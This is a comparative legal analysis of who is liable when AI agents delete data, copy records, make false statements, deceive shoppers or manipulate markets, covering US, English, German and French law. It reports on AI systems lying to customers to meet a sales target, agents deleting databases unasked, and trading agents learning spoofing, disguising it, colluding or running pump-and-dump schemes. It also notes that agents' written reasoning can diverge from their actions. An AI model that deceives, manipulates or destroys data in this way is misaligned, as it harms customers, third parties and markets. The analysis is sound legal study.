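Where the Karlsruhe approach applies, the claimant can recover the cost of rebuilding the data. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice considered a claim against a boy who, aged 12, had wiped out a business's data while trying to install a game on its computer. The court explained that the defendant owes the cost of reconstructing the data if that is possible, or the value the business lost if the data was unique and cannot be reconstructed.

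The Karlsruhe approach protects the owner of the disk, so it does not cover a firm that stores its records in the cloud. In a 2012 case about a deleted email account, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden accepted that the deletion could breach a contract, but it did not treat the stored messages as the user's property. PocketOS kept its database on Railway's machines. A German firm in that position would have a contract claim against its host but probably no property claim against a stranger, while a firm that owned its server might recover its full loss. Some German scholars would close this gap by recognising a separate right in one's own data.

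The owner of the server could still lose part of its claim. In 2003 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm refused to compensate a business for lost data because it had not kept proper backups, which the court thought any business should make daily. PocketOS' newest restorable backup was three months old.

Deliberately deleting data is a crime in Germany, and a victim can base a civil claim on the criminal statute wherever the data was stored. But the victim cannot rely on the statute if nobody intended the agent to delete anything.

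English law protects data less than the Karlsruhe court did. In *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. A repairer can keep a car until the bill is paid, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database, so the company had no such right. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone. Parliament had assets such as cryptocurrency in mind, and business records fit this category poorly because many people can hold identical copies at once.

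The firm could instead argue that the agent damaged the disk. In *R v. Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage to disks on university computers, reasoning that rearranging the magnetic particles damaged the disks even though they still worked. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, passed after his hacking, removed purely digital changes from the offence of criminal damage and made unauthorised changes a separate offence. A civil court could still adopt the reasoning in *Whiteley*, but that would help only a firm that owned the disk.

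American decisions support both sides. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), Nationwide ended its relationship with an insurance agent and took back the computer system it had leased to him, which held his customer records and personal emails. New York's highest court let him sue for conversion, the tort of taking control of someone else's property, because his electronic records served the same purpose as paper ones. But conversion requires a deliberate act of control, so it does not cover accidental deletion. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a pharmacy lost data when the computer system it had bought failed. A federal appeals court applying Missouri law held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim. The firm in Case 1 would cite *Thyroff* to argue that its records are property, and the application provider would cite *Rockport* to argue that contract law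 governs the loss.

A French court can skip the argument, because lost money counts as damage there whether or not the data is property.

### The new EU product rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (UE) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and treats the destruction of some data as harm in its own right. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by their defective products, and it takes effect mainly through the national laws that implement it. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet.

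Germany's Bundestag approved a new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 and confirms that it covers apps, cloud services, AI systems and privately used data. The provisions described below come from the bill that the German government sent to parliament in February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung 2026). A parliamentary committee reported on the bill before the vote (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

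The bill gives a claim only to a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, and only for three kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to a physical thing, other than the defective product itself or a thing used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

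The second and third items treat mixed use differently. If a defective product ruins a laptop and a calendar file that the owner uses for both work and family life, she can claim for the laptop but not for the file, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. This exclusion is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, a concern that also supports the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

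Compensation for deleted private data equals the cost of restoring it. Suppose a home assistant erases a family's photographs and a specialist recovers them for €2,000. The family can claim the €2,000 without showing that anyone was careless. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, so people can also claim for small losses. If the family can download the photographs again at no cost, it has usually suffered no financial loss to compensate.

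#### Who pays, and for what defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Under the German government's bill, courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and how the product is affected by its ability to keep learning. Writing poor code does not by itself make an agent defective, but an agent that deletes a user's files without being asked to is much more likely to count as defective.

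The manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, and the ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. It can therefore be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to issue one that was needed to keep the product safe. It can still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. With AI agents, this defence may depend largely on how courts describe the defect. A developer may have been unable to discover that a particular prompt would lead to a deletion, even though it knew that its agents sometimes delete data.

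Consumers can also sue companies other than the one they dealt with. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable as well. A family could therefore argue that an AI model was a defective component of the assistant and sue both the application provider and the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the provider's design of its product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative may have to pay. None of these companies can exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

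The evidence rules address the difficulty of seeing how AI systems work. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules, or if it plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can rely on a presumption of a defect, a causal link or both by showing that they are likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith concluded from an early German draft that such procedural changes would favour claimants.

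These rules cover none of the losses in Case 1. The firm used its database professionally and, if it is a company, is not a natural person either. A self-employed consultant would be a natural person but would still be excluded for using the data professionally. The 40 clients lost only trade, and the directive's preamble says that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability under these rules. The preamble also distinguishes the destruction of data from a leak, so nobody in Case 5 has a claim under the directive.

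A false answer raises a further difficulty because information as such is not a product. According to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, the new German rules do not cover the mere content of files, such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same distinction when it held that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. Unlike the newspaper's advice, the software that produces an answer is itself a product. But even if a court called a chatbot defective because of its false answers, the lender's $60,000 in Case 2 would still be pure economic loss.

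#### France and the timetable

France must also implement the directive by 9 December 2026. The Paris Bar's *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (March 2026) examined plans for doing so. The member of parliament Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister how the government intended to proceed (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. French courts would then have to apply the existing product liability articles of the Civil Code, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

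French businesses may have an advantage over German ones here. In a 2009 case about an alternator that caught fire in a Lyon hospital, the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not stop France from allowing strict product claims for damage to professional property. If France keeps that rule, the firm in Case 1 could argue that its database was such property. It would not have to prove fault, as it would under article 1240, but it would have to show that the agent was defective.

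The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or go into service on or after 9 December. They do not cover an agent sold in spring 2026, though a substantially changed later version might count as a new product.

The EU's planned AI Liability Directive would have covered claims that the product rules leave out, but the European Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and would have presumed causation under certain conditions.

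The proposal would have changed less than its name suggested, because it left each country to decide what counts as fault and which losses to compensate. In France, it might have helped the 40 clients prove causation. In Germany, they could have more easily proved how the agent deleted the records, but they still would have recovered nothing for lost trade alone.

### Intrusions and copied records

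When an agent copies a file, the original stays where it was, so trespass to chattels, the traditional tort for interfering with someone's belongings, fits badly. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), former Intel engineer Ken Hamidi had sent six waves of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. He breached no security barrier, and the computers kept working. Intel complained about the time its staff spent reading the messages and trying to block them. California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this lost time was not an injury to Intel's computers, because the tort requires damage to a system or interference with how it functions.

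On that reasoning, the firm in Case 5 has no trespass claim for its $80,000 inquiry. The firm in Case 1 has a stronger claim if a stranger's agent deletes its database, since a system that has lost its records no longer functions as it should. But the tort also requires intentional interference, and it is unclear whose intention would count.

#### Hacking statutes

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a victim of unauthorised access to sue whether or not data counts as property. The victim must usually prove at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The statute defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Both the $80,000 inquiry and the $150,000 rebuilding cost fit that definition. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the statute as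 concerned with technological harm such as corrupted files. A forensic inquiry should still qualify because the statute lists damage assessment as a loss, but victims of a leak may find it harder to claim for later misuse of the information.

People other than the computer's owner may also be able to sue. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a federal appeals court allowed people to sue over access to emails stored on a service provider's machines, because unauthorised access can harm those with rights in the data. If a stranger's agent had broken in, the 40 clients in Case 1 could use this decision to claim for their lost trade. They would have to show that they lost it because of an interruption of service, as the statute defines it. This is one of the few ways American law might compensate them.

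Two conditions narrow the route. The relevant violations require someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, so a deployer whose agent broke in without being told to can argue that no person did. The statute also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which protects a developer accused only of building an unsafe agent.

The firm in Case 5 may also have a claim under trade secret law. A customer list can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and the firm took reasonable steps to protect it, so poorly guarded records may not qualify. In the United States, England, France and Germany, a company can be liable for acquiring a secret if it knew, or should have known, that it was obtaining it unlawfully. A deployer that ignored warnings about its agent is therefore more likely to be liable than one that could not have known about the intrusion.

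#### The people in the records

The customers have a different claim, under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles a person to compensation for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The claim is against the organisation that decides how the data is used (the controller) or one that handles it on the controller's behalf. In Case 5 the obvious defendant is the firm itself, which can owe its customers compensation for inadequate security even if it was the victim of the intrusion.

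Several judgments have made such claims easier to bring, though they do not succeed automatically. In 2019, hackers published the data of more than six million people held by Bulgaria's tax agency. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation. The agency had to prove that its security was adequate, though the intrusion alone did not prove otherwise. In a 2024 case, a German shop mistakenly gave one customer's documents to another and recovered them within half an hour, apparently before anyone had read them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation.

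In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in a case about unknown people who had collected the details of some 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control of one's data is itself a harm, even without misuse or particular anxiety, and suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate. If the firm in Case 5 had 10,000 customers and all of them proved such a claim, it would owe about €1 million, many times the cost of its inquiry.

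English law kept the GDPR's main rules after Brexit but has been more cautious about compensating loss of control over data. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because the earlier data protection statute required each person to have suffered financial loss or distress. In *Farley v. Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' annual statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers could claim for a well-founded fear of misuse without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes.

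American customers face an earlier obstacle, because a federal court can hear a claim only if the harm is concrete. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts, because an unread error in a file had not harmed the others. Customers whose copied records have already appeared for sale would therefore be in a stronger position than those who know only that an agent saw them.

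For Case 5, these rules lead to the following likely results if the agent belonged to a stranger.

| System | Firm's $80,000 inquiry | Customers' harm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recoverable under the hacking statute if a person intended the access | Federal claim only for concrete harm |
| England | Trade secret claim possible; ordinary negligence claim unlikely | Financial loss, distress or well-founded fear |
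| France | Recoverable if fault and causation are proved | GDPR claim for actual harm |
| Germany | Trade secret claim possible; no damage to property | GDPR claim, including for loss of control |

### False statements about a person or firm

In Case 2, the person who relied on the false statement lost money. If the agent had instead called a solvent borrower insolvent and the lender had refused the loan, the borrower would be the victim. The borrower's claim would be in defamation, the tort of harming someone's reputation by making a false statement to others. Courts treat reputation as an interest in its own right, so a claimant can recover for cancelled contracts without needing an exception to the rule on pure economic loss.

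*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first such case over a chatbot's output to reach a decision on its merits in the United States. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. It falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl doubted this, soon established that it was wrong and published nothing. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds:

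- A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen warnings about errors and had reason to doubt the answer, would not have taken it as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, still less that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored the risk, which he had to prove as a public figure.
- He had suffered no damage that the law could compensate.

The first and third grounds depend heavily on Riehl's scepticism. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that its customers believed false claims in Google's AI-written search summaries and cancelled contracts as a result. It sued Google in 2025 over summaries, shown at the top of search results, according to which the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had actually sued other firms in the industry. Wolf River puts its losses at between $110 million and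 $210 million. If it can link the cancellations to the summaries, it will have evidence that Walters lacked. Under American constitutional law, it would still have to prove at least negligence, and a higher degree of fault if the court treats it as a public figure.

Neither the Georgia ruling nor Wolf River's claim requires a human to have written the false words. The difficult question is which human conduct to examine for carelessness, since a company may have tested its model thoroughly and still know that it will make some false statements. The judge in *Walters* was impressed by OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. A company that received a complaint and left the same falsehood online for months would find it harder to rely on that reasoning.

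German courts have been more willing to hold the operator responsible, at least by ordering it to stop making the false statement. In February 2024, the Regional Court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a website that publishes information about companies. The website's software had matched an official notice to the wrong business and reported that a solvent company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was automatic, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software and had published the results as its own. The court ordered the operator not to repeat the claim. In September 2025, the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely said that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

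An order to stop is easier to obtain than damages because it does not require proof of fault. For damages, section 824 of the German Civil Code is unusual in allowing recovery of purely financial loss caused by carelessness. It makes a person liable for spreading a false factual claim that endangers someone's credit or livelihood if the person knew or should have known that it was false. If a business connected its agent to out-of-date records and the agent made a false statement about a solvent borrower's credit, the borrower could use the section against the business, provided the business counts as having made the statement.

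In England a claimant suing for defamation does not have to prove that the publisher was careless, but a company must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss. One refused loan might meet that test for a small firm that needed the money to survive, but not for a large one that borrowed elsewhere the next day.

France restricts claims over false statements more than its general rule on fault suggests. Attacks on someone's honour or reputation fall under a press law of 1881, which usually gives victims three months to sue. The Cour de cassation held in 2000 that they cannot avoid that law by suing under the Civil Code instead. Criticism of a firm's products or services, however, can support an ordinary claim for fault. A firm may therefore have three months to sue if an agent falsely accuses it of fraud, but normally has five years if the agent falsely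 calls its products unreliable.

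## Fraud and market manipulation without human intent

A business that carelessly misinforms a stranger often owes her nothing, because it had no duty to protect her money. But in all four legal systems, someone who deliberately deceives another person must pay for the resulting loss, even if the loss is purely financial and the two have no contract. In Case 3, however, the lies that cost a stranger $40,000 came from an agent. The shopkeeper had only asked it to keep the shop profitable, and nobody at the developer knew the stranger existed.

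### Why a lie escapes the limits

The arguments for restricting claims over financial loss are much weaker when the defendant lied. A liar usually has a victim in mind, unlike a careless speaker, who may mislead people they never thought about. Heavy liability might discourage useful auditing, but discouraging lies does no similar harm. Buyers can ask for a lower price if they think a product may be poor, but those who believe a lie don't know to ask for a discount because of it.

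American courts often allow fraud claims despite the economic loss rule, even between companies with a contract. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made a helicopter part and issued certificates falsely stating that the part still met the agreed specification. The helicopter maker spent about $1.5 million finding and replacing the parts. California's Supreme Court let the helicopter maker recover in tort because the false certificates were a wrong separate from the breach of contract. Some states are less willing to allow such claims when the lie concerns only the quality of what the contract promised.

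Fraud can also increase the damages. In *Smith New Court v. Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a broker sold a large block of shares by lying about rival bids. The shares then collapsed because of an unrelated fraud inside the issuing company. The House of Lords still awarded the buyer more than £10 million, because a deceiver is liable for all the loss directly caused by the deceit, whether or not it was foreseeable.

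### Whose mind has to be guilty

In English and American law, a person suing for deceit must prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement
- the defendant knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true
- the defendant meant the claimant to act on it
- the claimant did so and lost money as a result.

American courts also require the claimant's reliance to have been justifiable. Such claims require scienter, a guilty state of mind, and carelessness is not enough. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus said that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors honestly thought was a formality. The authorities refused, the company failed, and an investor sued the directors. The House of Lords held that an honest belief is not fraudulent, however unreasonable it is.

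An AI agent's log may show that the agent had the correct facts when it wrote something false. But the defendant has to be a person or a company, and a company's knowledge is ordinarily that of the people who act for it. Courts are also reluctant to find dishonesty by combining what one innocent person knew with what another said. In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1951), an estate agent gave a buyer assurances about a bungalow without knowing about its defects. The owner knew about the defects but not about the assurances. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither had been dishonest. A shopkeeper who knows the truth about his goods, but not what his AI agent is telling customers, is in much the same position as the owner.

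The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also considered deceit by chatbot. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), it thought a developer or user could be liable only if they intended the false output, or were reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May add that the person must have known enough about the "representation's parameters", roughly the limits on what the chatbot would say. A&O Shearman point out that nobody has to have read the particular message, provided people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it. For example, a company that tells its agent to invent customer reviews could be liable even if nobody there reads them.

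Recklessness is the more promising argument in Case 3. In deceit it means indifference to the truth, not just a serious lack of care. A court could infer that the shopkeeper did not care if he received several complaints that the agent was lying and left it running, but probably not if he had no warning. The New Law Journal describes fraud claims over AI output produced without human involvement as "an uphill struggle".

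A developer may know more than the shopkeeper, but only in general terms. Suppose its tests show that a model lies in one sales conversation in 100,000. If shops use the model for ten million conversations, the developer can expect about 100 lies. American law sometimes treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to happen. However, the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical harm would apply that rule only when the harm is to a particular person or a small group in one place. Otherwise, a carmaker that knows some of its cars will crash would count as intending every crash. If courts reasoned the same way about fraud, the developer's statistics would show that it knew of a risk, but not that it intended to deceive anyone.

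### Looking to the programmer: Quoine v. B2C2

The leading case on the state of mind behind an automated transaction comes from Singapore and concerns mistake rather than fraud. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update several critical systems, the exchange's order book emptied. Quoine's software then forced two other customers, who had borrowed to trade, to buy the cryptocurrency ether at the best available price. The only substantial offers came from B2C2's program, which had fallen back on a preset price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

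Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked to Mr Boonen, who had written the program. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He would have needed to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to have the necessary knowledge. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability.

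Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not yet happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that it was enough to foresee the type of mistake and design the program to exploit it. The court also considered knowledge gained after programming, so that someone who later learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it has the same knowledge as someone who planned to exploit it from the start.

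The second part of this approach suits AI agents better than the first. The judges confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so a programmer's choices explain what they do. A language-model agent can respond differently to the same instruction, and much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. In Case 3, examining what the builders intended would probably reveal no plan to deceive shoppers. But a shopkeeper who learns that the agent is lying, and then keeps it selling because the lies are profitable, does intend to deceive them.

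### Could the agent's own intention count?

Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent has intentions in the relevant sense if it pursues ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. An agent that hired a hitman, for example, would easily count as committing an intentional wrong. Negligence is harder to attribute to an agent, because a model may produce a wrong diagnosis without making anything like a decision about risk. On this view, the agent in Case 3 intended to deceive, since deceit was its means of keeping the shop profitable.

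Even if a court found that the agent intended fraud, someone would still have to be held responsible for it. If courts treated the agent like an employee, the shopkeeper or the developer would be vicariously liable. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage but prefers to extend the law of negligence, partly because vicarious liability would miss others who may be at fault, such as a testing firm that grossly failed to check the model for a tendency to defraud.

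*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the premise that AI has no consciousness and cannot have a guilty mind. It proposes using an AI agent's behaviour as evidence about people instead. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for the care its makers took, and would trace each of these to human choices. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request is too general to prove that the user intended to infringe.

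In Case 3, the two approaches lead to different results. Suppose the developer had trained the agent by rewarding every completed sale, however the agent obtained it. Using Mukherjee and Chang's method, the stranger could identify that choice, which would help her prove fault. If every human choice was reasonable, she would have nobody to blame under their method but would still have a claim under vicarious liability.

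Both approaches need a reliable way to tell what an agent was aiming at, and its written reasoning may not provide one. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied AI agents that set prices or traded in simulated markets. Most of the agents that wrote about starting price wars never started one. They therefore tested behaviour directly, by copying a running market, changing one trader's action in the copy and comparing its rival's next action in the two markets. A court's expert could test the agent in Case 3 similarly, by running copies of it in situations where honesty was just as profitable. If the false statements disappeared, this would suggest that they had served the sales target and were not random errors.

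### Case 3 in four systems

If the stranger paid the shop under a contract, she has a simpler claim than fraud. American and English courts can set aside a contract over a false statement that was important to the buyer, even if the seller made it innocently, and order the seller to return the money. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 also gives her damages unless the shop proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A shopkeeper who did not know what his agent was saying would struggle to prove that, provided the court treats the agent's statement as the shop's. In the United States, she may also have a claim for negligent misrepresentation or under a state consumer protection law.

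These claims are worth little if the shop is insolvent. The developer did not receive her $40,000 and has no contract with her. American law leaves her without a remedy against the developer, a gap Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". Deceit fails because no human had the required intent, and negligence fails because the developer owed her no duty. English law probably leads to the same result.

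Under section 826 of the German Civil Code, a person who intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must pay compensation, including for pure economic loss. Intent includes recognising that harm was possible and accepting it, even without wanting it. Courts have sometimes inferred this intent from statements that a defendant made with no basis at all.

In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Volkswagen liable under section 826 to a man who had bought a used VW diesel from a dealer, even though he had no contract with the company and his loss was purely financial. People at Volkswagen had made a strategic decision to deceive the authorities with software that reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. If the software had learned to cheat the test by itself, the buyer would have had no such decision to rely on. He would also have struggled to establish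 one by combining what different employees knew, because the same court rejected that approach in 2016.

The stranger in Case 3 would therefore probably lose a claim against the developer under section 826. But she could sue the shop for breaching the duty of care that German law imposes during contract negotiations. That claim requires only negligence, such as putting an untested agent in charge of sales.

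In France, she does not need to prove intent to get damages from either defendant, because carelessness is enough, although cancelling the contract for fraud requires deliberate deception. She can recover the $40,000 from the developer if she proves that it carelessly released a model prone to deceiving customers and that this caused her loss.

### Do trading agents learn to manipulate by themselves?

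Case 4 assumes that a trading agent learns to mislead other traders without instruction. *The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 survey of the risks of AI in finance, describes two similar simulations. In one, researchers told a trading program only to maximise its profit, and it discovered spoofing whenever the market's rules let it place and cancel orders. In the other, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary market making, which is continuously offering to buy and sell.

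The best-known experiment in this field concerns collusion instead. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with two AI traders that were given an asset's true value. Other simulated participants traded at random, responded only to the price, or set the price based on the orders they received. A large order moves the price against the trader who places it, so the two AI traders would earn the most in total if both placed smaller orders.

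Both programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions, records how profitable each was in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. When there was little random trading, they captured on average about 75% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition.

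Dou and colleagues then disturbed the market to see what sustained the cooperation. A disturbance equal to about 0.25% of an average order had no effect. After a disturbance of 2.5% or more, both programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced their profits, and then returned to holding back. This resembles a cartel that punishes suspected cheating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, so they could no longer detect cheating, the extra profit disappeared.

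In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also traded less aggressively, but here because large orders sometimes lost heavily by chance. The programs then avoided such orders without trying them often enough to learn that they were profitable on average. This behavior, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity", did not involve either program punishing or even monitoring the other.

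In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", which he counted 322 times in 44 pages, and asked, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection matters legally because competition law generally requires an agreement, or at least coordination, between firms. The traders in this experiment also did nothing that manipulation rules clearly forbid, since they sent no false signals and only ordered less than competitors would have. The study therefore shows that trading programs can harm others without human intent, but it does not show them learning the fraud in Case 4.

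#### Language-model traders

Language models can begin with some knowledge of markets, so they don't have to discover every strategy by trial and error. Tran and Yu prompted 13 of them to trade or set prices without mentioning competition, collusion or punishment. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as aggressively as theory predicts for competitors. The smaller Qwen3-8B followed a rule that ignored market conditions, so it seemed highly competitive when there was little other trading and more restrained than a cartel when there was a lot.

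High profits alone do not show whether agents are coordinating, so they could easily mislead a regulator. After further training, in which a very small model traded against copies of itself, two copies earned 15% more than competitors would, about as much as a cartel. But when the researchers forced one copy to trade more aggressively, the other did not respond, and the model traded the same way with no rival present. In a pricing market, the same model was trained against a rival that undercut it and learned to match the rival's price cuts. In four of nine training runs, this made undercutting unprofitable.

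In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers traded in simulated auctions. According to the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), they were more inclined to collude when they could talk to each other, and the tendency varied between models. Instructions that stressed urgency or oversight also changed their behaviour. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) recorded language-model agents on a simulated exchange creating a token, promoting it and selling while others held it, a scheme known as pump and dump. This shows that agents can carry out such a scheme, but it is weaker evidence that they would devise one without a prompt.

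#### How far this is from a real market

Dou and colleagues present their work as a qualitative proof of concept. Their two traders used identical algorithms and could choose from only 15 order sizes. Across 1,000 sessions per experiment, they needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle on a strategy. At one period a second around the clock, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. A firm could train its agent in a simulator first, but the agent might learn strategies that fail against real traders.

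Newer methods learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that pricing programs could reach a collusive result within 50,000 periods. In 36% of his simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. His simulated market was simpler than a stock exchange, with two identical firms and no random changes in demand. Together, the experiments make Case 4 plausible but provide little evidence of how often it would happen on an exchange that monitors its traders.

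### Which manipulation rules require intent

Under American law, liability for fraud and market manipulation depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that investors suing under the main anti-fraud provision must prove scienter, and lower courts accept recklessness as sufficient. A separate provision on manipulative trading requires the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell.

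When a human designs a trading strategy, the design can prove that person's purpose. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing under the American statute, had commissioned a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within fractions of a second. At his trial, the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the orders to work like a decoy. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. In Case 4, no one could testify to such a conversation, so the traders would have to show that the deployer noticed the pattern and let it continue, or ignored an obvious danger that the agent would manipulate the market.

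The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effects. Placing or cancelling orders in a way that gives, or is likely to give, false signals about supply, demand or price can be manipulation whatever the trader intended, and the regulation expressly mentions algorithmic trading. A deployer has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice accepted by the regulator, but accepted practices are unlikely to include misleading orders. The firm in Case 4 could therefore break the rule even if no human intended to manipulate the market. The UK kept this definition after Brexit.

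#### Who may sue

The EU regulation does not say whether injured traders can claim compensation, so this depends mainly on national law. In Germany, the leading decision concerns IKB, a bank that played down its exposure to risky American mortgages in a press release in July 2007. An investor bought its shares shortly before the bank revealed that it was in crisis. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice held that the ban on manipulation then in force protected the market as a whole, not individual investors, so the investor could not base a damages claim on it. The court did let him pursue a separate claim over the bank's failure to publish inside information promptly.

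The EU regulation replaced that German ban in 2016, and lawyers disagree about whether the IKB ruling still applies. Those who want to allow claims cite *Muñoz* (2002), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to enforce an EU regulation on grape labelling against a competitor in a civil court. If the IKB reasoning still applies, the traders in Case 4 can rely only on section 826, which requires intent, and nobody in that case intended the harm.

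French investors can rely on the general rule on liability for fault. A breach of the market rules can count as fault, so investors don't have to show that those rules were meant to protect them. English traders have no private claim under the market abuse rules, and a claim in deceit would require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

| System | Can the deployer break the manipulation rules without intent? | The traders' claim in Case 4 |
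|---|---|---|
| United States | Generally no, though recklessness can be enough | Possible under federal statutes if they prove scienter and loss |
| England | Yes | None under the market rules; deceit requires scienter |
| Germany | Yes | Uncertain under the EU rule; section 826 requires intent |
| France | Yes | Possible if they prove fault and a direct loss |

### Proving each trader's loss

Even a trader with a good legal claim has to prove that the false orders cost her money. If the orders raise a share's price by three cents for five seconds, someone who buys 10,000 shares in that time pays $300 too much, while someone who sells 10,000 gains $300. A person who trades an hour later has probably lost nothing. An active trader may have bought during one false price movement and sold during another, so she has to subtract her gains from her losses.

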